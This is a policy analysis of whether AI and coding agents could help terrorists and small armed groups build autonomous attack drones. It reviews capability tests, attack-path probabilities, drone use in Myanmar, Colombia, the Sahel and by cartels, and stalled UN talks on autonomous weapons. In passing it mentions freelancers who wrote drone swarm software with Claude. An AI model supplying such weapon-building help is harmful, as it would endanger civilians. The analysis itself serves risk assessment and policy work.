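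Fishman lists three drawbacks of autonomous weapons: they may hit the wrong target, a complex and expensive system may fail, and killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. Fishman thinks these drawbacks will restrain states more than terrorists, because terrorists have often accepted imprecise weapons and attacked undefended targets.

The point about political costs is sound for groups that want to kill strangers, but less so for others. Fishman acknowledges that many terrorist groups calibrate their violence carefully, and an insurgency that depends on local support has reason to avoid killing its supporters. The point about failure is doubtful for a small group, because a cell that has spent months on three drones and may get only one chance has more to lose from an unreliable weapon than an army with a steady supply.

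Fishman infers that because terrorists tolerate imprecision, they can manage with weaker models that anyone can download. Software that distinguishes vehicles by size, or people by their appearance, would be useless to most armies but good enough for some terrorists. Fishman expects such tools to do little against concealed and defended troops in Ukraine, but thinks they could be disastrous if used against civilians.

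This step confuses two kinds of precision. An attacker may not care exactly who dies, which lowers the standard for recognition, but the drone must still fly stably, keep track of what it has recognised and reach its destination. In Anthropic's simulation, the test marked the vehicle for the models, so they did not have to choose a target, and the open-weight model's software still missed a parked car 85 per cent of the time.

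Weak recognition software is most useful to an attacker who cares about the type of victim but will tolerate many mistakes, as some racist and sectarian killers do. An attacker who does not mind whom the weapon hits gains little from software that can tell people apart, and one who wants to kill only a particular person or kind of person needs the software to be right. This complicates Fishman's claim that the critical feature of AI weapons will be their ability to destroy "discriminately, rather than at a catastrophic scale".

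Fishman's next premise, that open models run on cheap devices without anyone's supervision, is true, and it was true of perception models years before the essay appeared. A lack of software therefore cannot have been the only thing holding terrorists back, and Fishman does not cite an autonomous attack by a terrorist group.

Fishman's most important premise is that AI lets less skilled people do what once took an expert. It has made good programmers better, Fishman writes, but it has also turned mediocre engineers into good ones and "non-engineers into builders". If the same happens with weapons, many more people will be able to attack from a distance. Fishman answers the objection that terrorists have not yet done this by arguing that they adopt technology late. In 2007, researchers at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was still using web forums instead of social media, and three years later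 it was moving to social media in earnest. Fishman concludes that such attacks are inevitable and will probably happen within a few years.

The analogy shows that a delay does not prove safety. But al-Qaeda's supporters could join a social network in a few minutes and lost nothing if it went badly, whereas building a weapon takes longer, requires materials and can kill the builder.

### The skills that remain

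Paterson and Khalil published their brief two weeks after Fishman's essay and agree with much of it. They warn that drones are becoming easier to modify, and that the war in Ukraine has shown how much people can do with ordinary components and open-source software. Their work had funding from the Australian Federal Police, so they had no obvious reason to play down the threat. Even so, they write that domestic extremists will not be able to reproduce armies' battlefield capabilities, and that developing autonomous navigation requires "advanced coding capability, testing infrastructure, and specialist knowledge". They consider 3D printing a much easier way for extremists to improve a drone.

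The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a product can become easier to use without becoming easier to make. A pilot with good guidance software needs less practice, as Ukrainian soldiers found, but somebody had to write, test and repeatedly correct that software. Fishman's conclusion follows more easily if terrorists can get a finished system from someone else. Russell warned in 2022 that one capable person could adapt the software and others could copy it. The barrier described in the Lowy brief would then apply mainly to the first builder, although the copyists would still have to make the software work with their own aircraft.

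Another objection is that attackers may not want the technology, because small groups tend to have one chance and an unfamiliar weapon brings new ways to fail. In 2022 *Cascading chaos*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, counted 440 cases in which non-state actors had used drones, and noted that drones were spreading and "did not need AI". Brookings expected AI to make such attacks more efficient and lethal, but considered it an amplifier of an existing threat. Human pilots work well enough for jihadists in West Africa. They still mostly arm cheap commercial quadcopters, as Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* reported in February 2026.

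This preference for proven weapons can change once somebody succeeds with a new one. Commercial drones were an odd choice for a terrorist fifteen years ago. Jamming could also push groups towards autonomy, as it did in Ukraine, if their targets acquire jammers. But the preference explains why groups can have access to a technology for years without using it, and it makes Fishman's forecast of a few years less certain than the spread of the software alone would suggest.

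### What coding agents change

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them, reads the errors and corrects them with little human help. The trials above mostly involved older models, or people working alongside them. Of the requirements in the Lowy brief, coding agents most directly affect the need for advanced coding.

Anthropic's second robot dog experiment shows how quickly this has changed. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the tasks from the previous August to a newer Claude model, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without AI had taken 361 minutes, the team with AI 181, and the model under ten. The model easily connected to the robot's sensors, which had taken the human teams most of their time.

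The agent still failed at the last task. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it roughly the right way, but it could not correct its movements precisely enough to bring the ball back. People managed this with a hand controller after a little practice. One of Anthropic's researchers with more experience in robotics did write a program that fetched the ball, but doing so took knowledge a garage builder might lack.

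Results for drones are similar. In Project Pilot, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tested 15 models on a task similar to aerial surveillance, in which a small drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the task into five parts, and its staff, working with coding agents, set a standard for each. The best model met the standard on four parts in at least one of ten attempts, but on only three when its attempts were averaged. It failed the part that required building a map of the office from video. When it flew the real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it. Models' average results were about six months behind their best ones.

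Splitting the task into parts showed that the model was closer to succeeding than one failed flight would suggest. Anthropic expects the whole job to become possible suddenly once the mapping works. That is plausible, since Andon Labs' staff had already completed the job with AI help. The test used slow drones in one office with few people, so success there would not show that a drone could do the same outdoors.

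Other tests from autumn 2026 found the same unevenness when models control machines directly instead of writing software for them. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on six tasks with real robot arms and found them capable but too imprecise and inefficient for practical use. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, small open models navigated well but often failed to follow the required procedure or recognise when they had finished.

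Coding agents therefore greatly weaken the Lowy brief's first barrier. A person who could not write a control program in 2024 can now ask for one. Coding agents also lower the barrier of specialist knowledge, though someone who cannot read a program has trouble telling whether it is sound or merely runs. During the first robot dog experiment, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot in time. The code did exactly what the team had asked, and the mistake was in the team's arithmetic.

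Testing is the barrier that agents change least. They can run simulations, and the Russian freelancers did, but a simulation includes only the problems its designer thought of. Real test flights take space and time, each crash may destroy a drone, and neighbours may notice the noise. Anthropic concluded that nothing replaces hardware testing for weapons that have to work reliably, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint for now.

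It is less clear how much of this reaches someone who relies on open-weight models. The open-weight model in Anthropic's simulation lagged badly on the difficult tasks and only slightly on the simplest. Anthropic expects that gap to close and warns against treating it as a safeguard. If the gap does close, a small group will be able to get more skill from these models, but its practical problems will stay much the same.

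### The attack path

The effect of borrowed skill on the chance of an attack depends on everything else that has to go right. Analysts call the chain of steps from intention to harm an attack path, and each step in it can fail or be discovered. If there are five steps, and *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances of completing each one after completing those before it, the chance of completing them all is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

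As an invented example, suppose that each step of a plot has a 60 per cent chance of success, and that AI raises that chance to 90 per cent for one step. Suppose also that the police have a 10 per cent chance of stopping the attacker at each step.

| Invented scenario | Calculation | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help, no police | 0.6⁵ | 7.8% |
| AI help with one step, no police | 0.6⁴ × 0.9 | 11.7% |
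| No AI help, police | 0.6⁵ × 0.9⁵ | 4.6% |
| AI help with one step, police | 0.6⁴ × 0.9 × 0.9⁵ | 6.9% |

AI help makes the attack one and a half times as likely to succeed, with or without the police. Policing cancels that effect only if it is new, because the attacker's chance is 7.8 per cent with neither AI nor police and 6.9 per cent with both. If the police were already there, AI raises the chance from 4.6 to 6.9 per cent, and bringing it back down would take a further 8 per cent chance of interception at every step.

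Help with one step has a limited effect when the others remain difficult. Even if AI made that step certain, the chance of success without police intervention would be 13 per cent. The effect is much larger if the step was the main obstacle. With four steps at 90 per cent and one at 10 per cent, the attack succeeds 6.6 per cent of the time, and raising the weak step to 60 per cent increases that to 39 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Fishman and the Lowy brief is about which step was the main obstacle. Coding agents matter a great deal if it was programming, and much less if it was explosives, testing or secrecy.

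The simple calculation also assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others, but someone careful and competent is likely to do well at all of them. If half of all plotters have a 90 per cent chance at every step and the other half have 30 per cent, the average at each step is still 60 per cent, but almost 30 per cent of plots succeed if police do not intervene, instead of 7.8. Nearly all the successes come from the competent half. Raising one step to 90 per cent for everyone triples the weaker half's chance of success, but only from 0.24 to 0.73 per cent, so the overall rate barely changes. An assistant that brings beginners up to a good standard at one task can therefore produce a large uplift in a trial but very little extra harm, unless it also helps them with the other steps.

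People can also try again after a failure, which the formula ignores. A second try raises the chance of completing a step from 60 per cent to 84 per cent, and a group then completes five such steps 42 per cent of the time. Coding agents make second tries at software quick and cheap. Second tries with hardware are slower, and each gives the police another chance to intervene. If the police have a 10 per cent chance of intervening at every try, the chance of completing all five steps falls from 42 per cent to 21 per cent.

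The number of attempts may matter more than any of this. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. In the table's case with police, 100 attempts produce 4.6 expected successes without AI and 6.9 with it. If easier tools also doubled the attempts, there would be 13.8, three times the figure without AI. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, writes that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks by extremists more than a lack of motivation. If so, many people might try if it looked easier.

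Those newcomers would probably be less competent than the people who would have tried anyway, so doubling the attempts would not necessarily double the successes. Many of them could also use other weapons, and uplift is measured against those. A plotter who gives up a simple weapon for a drone that doesn't fly properly is less dangerous, at least until the drone works.

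## How armed groups and criminals have used drones so far

Armed groups have flown drones for more than twenty years and have attacked with them regularly for about ten. Police in countries at peace have foiled several plots by individuals, but organisations with money, recruits and often territory carried out nearly all the recorded attacks.

### Counting the groups

Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit organisation that collects reports of political violence around the world, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. The groups include insurgents, militias, gangs and transnational cartels, and in 2025 they flew drones in at least 17 countries.

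ACLED's figures suggest that fewer groups are now starting to use drones each year, although it described the growth since 2020 as exponential. If 58 groups were new in 2025 and the other 411 had all started in the previous four years, about 100 groups a year would have started in that period. Some probably started before 2021, which would lower that average, and the 2025 figure omits the last weeks of the year because ACLED published it on 11 December. Even so, 58 new groups is hard to reconcile with exponential growth.

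The total of 469 also counts all groups equally. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, made its first recorded drone attack in September 2023, when it dropped two bombs on a rival militia and neither exploded. That attack counts as much towards the total as a cartel's weekly bombing of its rivals. Myanmar has hundreds of resistance groups, many of them small, so one war may account for a large share of the total.

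ACLED's attack figures need as much care. ACLED (2026) defines an "air/drone strike" as an air-to-ground attack with no other fighting around it, and counts all strikes by the same side on the same place on the same day as one event.

| What happens | How ACLED records it | Effect on a count of drone strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten drones hit one army base in a day | One strike event | Nine strikes disappear |
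| Drones support an assault on a town | A battle, with the drones mentioned in a written note | The strikes are missing |
| Soldiers shoot down an armed drone before it does any damage | "Disrupted weapons use" | The attempt is missing |
| Drones hit five districts of one city in a day | Five events if ACLED divides that city into districts, otherwise one | Cities are hard to compare |

Most of these rules lower the numbers, but mistakes can raise them, because ACLED collects reported information and reports often conflict. On 29 January 2026, Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport and air base in Niamey, the capital of Niger. In *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, ACLED's Ladd Serwat (2026) wrote that some reports described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, while others described drones carrying explosives. If the drone reports were right, Serwat wrote, it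 was the branch's first use of an explosive drone in Niger. But *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass 2025) says the same branch killed 64 soldiers in a drone attack at Eknewan, also in Niger, eight months earlier. The two analysts appear to disagree about whether the Eknewan attack involved armed drones.

Researchers do not agree on where most attacks happen either. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) states that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 strike events by resistance groups in Myanmar alone. Both figures can be right only if groups in the Middle East and North Africa carried out about 19,000 attacks, or if the 90 per cent figure covers a different period or counts individual drones rather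 than strike events.

### Islamic State, 2014–2018

Before Islamic State, the best-known non-state drone programmes belonged to groups with state sponsors. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran supports, flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004, and the Palestinian group Hamas followed more slowly, also with Iranian help. Islamic State had no such sponsor and used commercial drones on a larger scale than any terrorist group before it.

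Islamic State first used drones for filming. In August 2014 it published drone footage of Tabqa Air Base in Syria, shot before it captured the base. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, its drones followed enemy troops, guided suicide drivers and showed gunners where their shells were landing. Later the group dropped grenades and small bombs from drones, and in October 2017 it released a video of a drone destroying a Syrian munitions depot.

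Islamic State used drones that anyone could buy, but its programme relied on resources that a small cell in a city does not have. The group had a committee for weapons manufacturing and a brigade dedicated to drones, which produced munitions to a common standard. It bought aircraft and parts through businesses in the civilian market, and for several years it controlled a large territory where its members could practise with little opposition.

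Islamic State also filmed its attacks for propaganda. The videos exaggerated how effective the drones were, but other groups still learned from them. Over the following years, affiliates of Islamic State and al-Qaeda in Africa began using commercial drones, at first mostly for reconnaissance and filming. Hamas used commercial drones on 7 October 2023 to knock out cameras and observation posts on the Gaza border.

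### Myanmar

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in 2021. The army's opponents include long-established ethnic armies and new groups formed after the coup, and none of them has an air force. According to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), resistance groups made their first reported drone strike in December 2021. They converted photography and farming drones, then learned to assemble their own. By mid-2025, their drones had struck more than 600 places.

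Many of the new drone crews in Myanmar's rebel groups were young people from the cities who learned from YouTube tutorials and footage of the war in Ukraine (DW, *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, 2025). A 27-year-old IT engineer leads one unit of about 60 people. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes the rapid spread of drones to commercial parts, freely available knowledge and informal networks in which groups taught one another.

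These crews came closer to being garage builders than any other armed group described here. Many began without a sponsor or military training, but they had safe territory and help from ethnic armies that already ran weapons factories.

Myanmar's resistance groups had their best period in late 2023, when an alliance of three ethnic armies and its allies drove the army out of much of northern Shan state. DW reports an estimate that they dropped about 20,000 bombs from drones in the campaign, almost ten times the number of strike events that ACLED recorded for all resistance groups in the whole war. In January 2024, ACLED counted more than 130 strike events by the resistance and five or six by the army.

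High-profile attacks were much harder. In November 2024, resistance groups sent 24 drones against an airbase and a neighbouring army base at Meiktila and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. They had planned the operation for almost a year and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack.

The army then caught up. It set up its own drone force with training from China and Russia, put jammers around its larger bases and gave portable ones to its troops. China meanwhile restricted exports of drones and parts to Myanmar, which made them scarcer and more expensive for the resistance. In February 2025 the army carried out nearly 50 strike events and the resistance fewer than 40. ACLED's Su Mon Thant told DW that in the time a resistance group needs to obtain two drones, the army can order a thousand from China. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jammers and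 went back to fighting on the ground.

ACLED's figures may overstate the decline in the resistance's drone strikes. They exclude drones used during battles, and ACLED found that the army's improvements hurt the resistance most in isolated strikes outside battles. If resistance groups now save their drones for battles, part of the decline is only a change in how ACLED classifies their attacks. But interviews with fighters suggest that much of it is real. The IT engineer, for example, told DW that jammers were severely disrupting the unit's drones.

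The more recent numbers are hard to interpret. *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* (Su Mon Thant, 2026) reports more than 4,700 drone strikes since 2021. About eight months earlier, ACLED's figures for the two sides up to May 2025 totalled about 2,700. If both totals count the same thing, the pace rose to some 250 strikes a month, from fewer than 90 in February 2025. The larger total may instead include strikes during battles. Horsey, the International Crisis Group's adviser on Myanmar, judged in October 2025 that the army had reduced the resistance's advantage but not eliminated it.

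Both sides' drones harmed civilians. ACLED attributed at least 191 deaths to the army's drone strikes by mid-2025, at least 158 of them civilians, although reports probably miss many of the fighters who died. A jammed drone can still do harm. In November 2023 the army jammed a resistance drone over the town of Muse, and it crashed into a monastery while carrying explosives, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk.

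### Colombia

Colombia's armed groups fund themselves through cocaine and illegal mining, and several grew out of the FARC, the guerrilla army that signed a peace agreement in 2016. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) compares two counts of their drone attacks.

| Year | Ministry of Defence | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 61 | 38 |
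| 2025 | 333 | 149 |

The ministry counted no attacks in 2023, although the first dates from 2018. By 2025 its figure was more than twice ACLED's. ACLED's rules on merging strikes and coding battles could explain much of the gap, and the ministry presumably hears from its own troops about attacks that no newspaper covers. Between 2024 and 2025, attacks rose more than fivefold by the ministry's count and almost fourfold by ACLED's, and the number of municipalities affected rose from 12 to 41.

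Attacks kept increasing in 2026, but at a slower rate. The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, counted 323 attacks between January and September, 95 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026). That implies about 166 attacks in the first nine months of 2025, more than ACLED recorded for the whole year. Comparing the foundation's 323 with the ministry's 333 would understate the increase, at only about 30 per cent on an annual basis. Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026) gives a total of 358 attacks between January and November. This cannot be a continuation of the foundation's count, because it would leave only 35 attacks for the weeks after September, while the same Mexican newspaper reports that attacks between August and early November were up by 140 per cent.

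The most detailed casualty figures come from Colombia's ombudswoman, Iris Marín. B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026), a Danish news report, gives her count of 121 drone attacks from January to May, which killed 21 people, about one for every six attacks, and wounded 145. About a third of the people hit were civilians, although the groups mainly aimed at soldiers and police. In one of the deadliest recent attacks, in November, drones killed four soldiers on patrol in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border.

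Cheap drones only partly explain the attacks in Colombia. The groups also had more reason to attack by any means, because peace talks collapsed, the army stepped up its air raids on them, and a new president took office in August and began a security crackdown. The Colombian army also lacks the jammers and mass-purchased drones that Myanmar's army used to recover. The previous government launched a $1.8 billion counter-drone programme earlier in 2026, but it never materialised.

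### Mexican cartels and Ukrainian training

Mexican cartels began using commercial drones in the early 2010s, mostly to support smuggling. Over the past four years they have used them as weapons against rival cartels, police officers and civilians, according to *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), an analysis by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET). The Jalisco New Generation Cartel and the Sinaloa Cartel are among the biggest users. David Mora, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, said the cartels now adapt commercial delivery drones to carry larger loads of explosives, according to Greater Belize Media.

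Headlines have claimed that cartel members slipped into Ukraine for drone training. GNET more cautiously refers to growing evidence that members "may" be seeking combat experience directly, besides learning from online material. Its source for the training is a January 2026 item in *Small Wars Journal*, whose headline attributes the claim to another report. This is reason to think that some members sought training, but it does not establish that they completed any, that they brought the skills home, or that attacks in Mexico changed as a result. Cartels could also have learned the same tactics without sending anyone, since they can afford to hire pilots and combat footage from Ukraine is free to watch.

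The evidence for Ukrainian training is much stronger in Mali, where the army and Russian paramilitaries are fighting separatists and jihadists. A spokesman for the separatist Azawad Liberation Front told Reuters that Ukrainians had given its members a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's drone unit first used one-way attack drones the following July. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) cites a CNN report that about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the separatists, and that one of them coordinated operations remotely. The separatists deny that Ukrainians took a direct part in operations, and Ukraine rejects accusations of supporting illegal armed groups in the region. If CNN is right, the separatists resemble a state-sponsored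 group more than a self-taught one.

JNIM, the separatists' ally, is the most frequent user of drones in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. ACLED attributed 187 drone attacks to it between 2023 and mid-November 2026. Attacks by the separatists and their predecessors bring the total to 235 in four West African countries. JNIM mostly drops bombs, but analysts told Reuters that it flew more drones directly into targets in 2026. Reuters could not determine whether JNIM benefited from the Ukrainian course. Dass describes a possible route through a separatist officer linked to the group's drone operations, who joined JNIM in mid-2024. JNIM's drone activity increased after the officer arrived.

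### Plateaus and bursts

Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who study terrorism, argued in 2025 that terrorists' use of drones changes in bursts, with long periods of little change between them. They compared this to punctuated equilibrium, the theory in evolutionary biology that species evolve in the same way. In their account, terrorists experimented with little success from the 1990s to 2014, Islamic State transformed the field between 2014 and 2018, and other groups then spent about six years copying its methods. The Houthis in Yemen, who developed long-range drones with Iranian help, were a rare exception. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expected the war in Ukraine to set off another burst, in which extremists would use more drones with greater speed and range, and AI would make them more accurate.

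The theory's plateau from 2018 to 2024 is in methods. The number of groups using drones grew during those years, and most of ACLED's 469 groups had attacked with drones before 2025. In January 2024 alone, ACLED recorded at least 130 strike events by resistance groups in Myanmar. These groups are not a strict test of the theory, because it concerns violent extremists and most of Myanmar's resistance would not qualify. Colombia's traffickers would not qualify either, though their attacks did multiply in 2025, as the theory would predict.

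Jihadists in Africa are a fairer test, and their figures look like the start of a burst. ADF Magazine, published by U.S. Africa Command, reported nearly 60 drone attacks by armed groups across Africa in 2025, nearly three times the 2024 total. JNIM and the Malian separatists accounted for more than half. If ADF's count is comparable with ACLED's, the two groups carried out at most about 80 of their 235 attacks before 2026 and at least 150 in 2026. But the two counts may follow different rules, and ACLED could have recorded more attacks in the earlier years.

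The timing of the first attacks also suggests that drone skills spread through people at least as much as through videos or software. JNIM first attacked with a drone in 2023, the Malian separatists in 2024, Islamic State's branch in Nigeria in December 2024 and its Somali branch in January 2025. Dass explains the pattern differently: African groups generally begin by filming and scouting with drones and turn to attacks after a period of experiment. On this view each group moves at its own pace, and al-Shabaab in Somalia, which was using drones by 2020, had still not attacked with an armed one by October 2025. But it would be a coincidence for four groups to start attacking within about sixteen months if they had developed independently, and they had not. Thirteen Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad region in late 2024, shortly before the Nigerian branch's first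 armed drone attack, and Ukrainians had trained the separatists.

Only part of what Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage forecast has happened so far. Attacks are more frequent, and fast FPV drones have reached the Sahel. There is less evidence of longer-range attacks. Ethiopian rebels reportedly attacked the capital, Addis Ababa, with drones in October 2026, but the drones may have been launched from nearby. There is no good evidence that armed groups or criminals have used true swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another without pilots, or AI that chooses targets.

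The theory is also hard to disprove because the boundaries between its periods were drawn after the fact. The Islamist group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham used FPV drones and its own drone factories in the offensive that brought it to power in Syria in December 2024, and Ukraine reportedly sent it about 150 drones and 20 operators. That could be the end of the plateau, the beginning of the burst or another exception. The biological comparison also leaves out that a group's opponents adapt. As Myanmar shows, an army with money and jammers can take away in a year the advantage its enemies spent two or three years building.

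### Drones that choose their own targets

As of early December 2026, no non-state group is confirmed to have attacked with a drone that chose its own target. A few episodes can be mistaken for exceptions if one overlooks who flew the drone and how.

The best-known possible case of an autonomous drone attack is the use of the factory-made Kargu-2 in Libya, but both the drone's autonomy and the identity of its users remain in dispute. The Reuters article on Mali describes a drone that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle and dives. That may suggest terminal guidance, but the drone was an FPV model, a type flown by a remote pilot, and Reuters does not mention any onboard software. ACLED's report on Myanmar describes one-way attack drones that hover, identify targets and then launch their own attacks. Those drones belonged to the army, and the description would fit an operator watching the video equally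 well. No known attack has used the swarm software that the Russian freelancers wrote with Claude.

The absence of a confirmed case is limited evidence that none has occurred. ACLED does not systematically record what type of drone an attacker used, or whether a person or software selected the target. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials needed computers from unexploded drones to argue that software had selected the target, and even that evidence is open to dispute. Investigators in northern Mali or rural Colombia rarely have the same access or equipment. Terminal guidance would be even harder to detect, because a drone steering itself in its last seconds can look the same on video as one flown by a good pilot.

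Armed groups have an incentive to publicise a first autonomous attack, because they film their attacks for propaganda. They have also had little need for autonomy so far. The separatists in Mali had a working drone unit within about ten months of a 30-day course, and Dass found that African armies still lacked the equipment to cut the link between a pilot and a drone. Myanmar's resistance has the strongest reason to want a drone that flies without a radio signal, but none of the innovations Horsey lists there is software that picks targets.

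## Why arms control between states misses small groups

Most arms control consists of promises governments make to one another, and insurgents, cartels and lone plotters cannot join a weapons treaty. Some treaties still cover them by requiring each government to enforce the rules on everyone in its territory. How useful arms control is against garage-scale weapons depends largely on whether that approach can work for something as ordinary as a drone.

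### How a weapons treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is among the most thorough arms control treaties. Its 193 member states have promised never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Members with stocks had to declare and destroy them, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague check compliance. Every member must also make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids.

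| Step | Chemical weapons | A drone that a private person arms |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Governments renounce the weapon | The maker has promised nothing |
| National law | Making or keeping the weapon is a crime for everyone | A state can ban armed drones, but the drone and the software are legal on their own |
| Declaration | States list their stocks, and companies report their dealings in certain chemicals | The maker has no reason to declare anything, and millions of people own similar drones |
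| Verification | Inspectors visit the declared sites | Inspectors have no declared site to visit |

Only national law applies to someone making weapons in a garage, and a country may not have the necessary law until after an attack. Japan had no law against making the nerve agent sarin until April 1995, a month after the Aum Shinrikyo cult released it on the Tokyo subway.

Sarin is easier to outlaw than a drone because nobody has an innocent reason to keep it at home, so possession alone can be a crime. Many farmers and engineering students own a drone, a small computer and a perception model, so police who found all three in a house would have little reason to suspect a weapon. They become one only when somebody arms the drone, which could happen shortly before an attack.

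Autonomy is hard to verify even between armies. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but the owner of a remotely piloted aircraft can make it autonomous within a day by changing its software.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from the early 1980s and has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members include all the major military powers, an important difference from some other weapons treaties, according to the Dutch government. The members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2016, and in 2023 they asked it to formulate the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

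The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version omits references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. It refers only to the laws of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole.

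Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them belong to the CCW and make up 55 per cent of its members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block the rest. Türkiye joined the consensus in September only on the understanding that the experts' text created no new legal obligations, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A few days later Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

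The CCW's review conference, held about every five years, met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. After a week, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

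The UN General Assembly decides by majority, with no vetoes, but its resolutions on this subject are not binding. It adopted one each December from 2023 to 2025. In the latest, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), it asked the CCW's members to finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations".

### Non-state actors in the texts

In the preamble to its 2025 resolution, the Assembly expresses concern about the spread of autonomous weapons "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", but the four paragraphs containing its requests and decisions include no measure to prevent that spread. In guiding principles adopted in 2019, the experts in Geneva had also advised states to consider, when developing or buying autonomous weapons, the risk that terrorist groups could acquire them.

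The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft as of December 2025, does not mention non-state actors by name. It covers some of them indirectly by affirming that the laws of war impose obligations on "parties to armed conflict and individuals" as well as on states. But its clause against manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring unlawful autonomous weapons is addressed only to states.

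Another clause in the draft requires states to prevent and suppress violations of international law by people under their jurisdiction. This is the closest the draft comes to requiring states to stop a garage builder. But the laws of war apply only in armed conflict, so someone who builds a weapon in a country at peace has probably not broken international law. A government could comply with the clause without passing any law against building the weapon.

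The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, records that the chair removed a paragraph from the draft in the final week of talks. According to Austria, the paragraph had covered manufacturing. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and the chair feared that "should" would water down existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers of autonomous technology or its diversion to unauthorised people.

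In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that non-state armed groups might acquire or modify autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and that criminals or terrorists might use them. The ICRC proposed a stronger rule, a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. If states had no such weapons, armed groups could not steal or buy them from states.

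The experts' definition, at least, would include home-made weapons. On 4 September the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designer's purpose. It would therefore cover a camera drone that somebody had armed and converted to choose its own targets.

### Rules that already bind armed groups

The laws of war bind armed groups as well as armies if the fighting is intense enough and the group organised enough for the violence to count as an armed conflict. A rebel commander who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime, whether the weapon is a rifle or a drone. These laws apply to JNIM in Mali and to Myanmar's resistance groups, but not to a lone plotter in a city at peace. Lawyers disagree about whether they apply to Mexico's cartels.

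These rules mostly govern how a group fights rather than what it builds. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines and booby-traps goes somewhat further. It binds every side in a civil war, including the rebels, covers many improvised devices, and forbids member states to transfer mines to anyone except another state. The protocol is a useful precedent because states agreed to it under the same convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons.

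The UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members. In Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered states to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists and to treat the planning and preparation of terrorist acts as serious crimes. Resolution 2370 of August 2017 was its first devoted to keeping weapons from terrorists. By then Islamic State had dropped bombs from drones over Mosul, and the Council condemned the flow of drones, drone components, small arms and parts for home-made bombs to the group.

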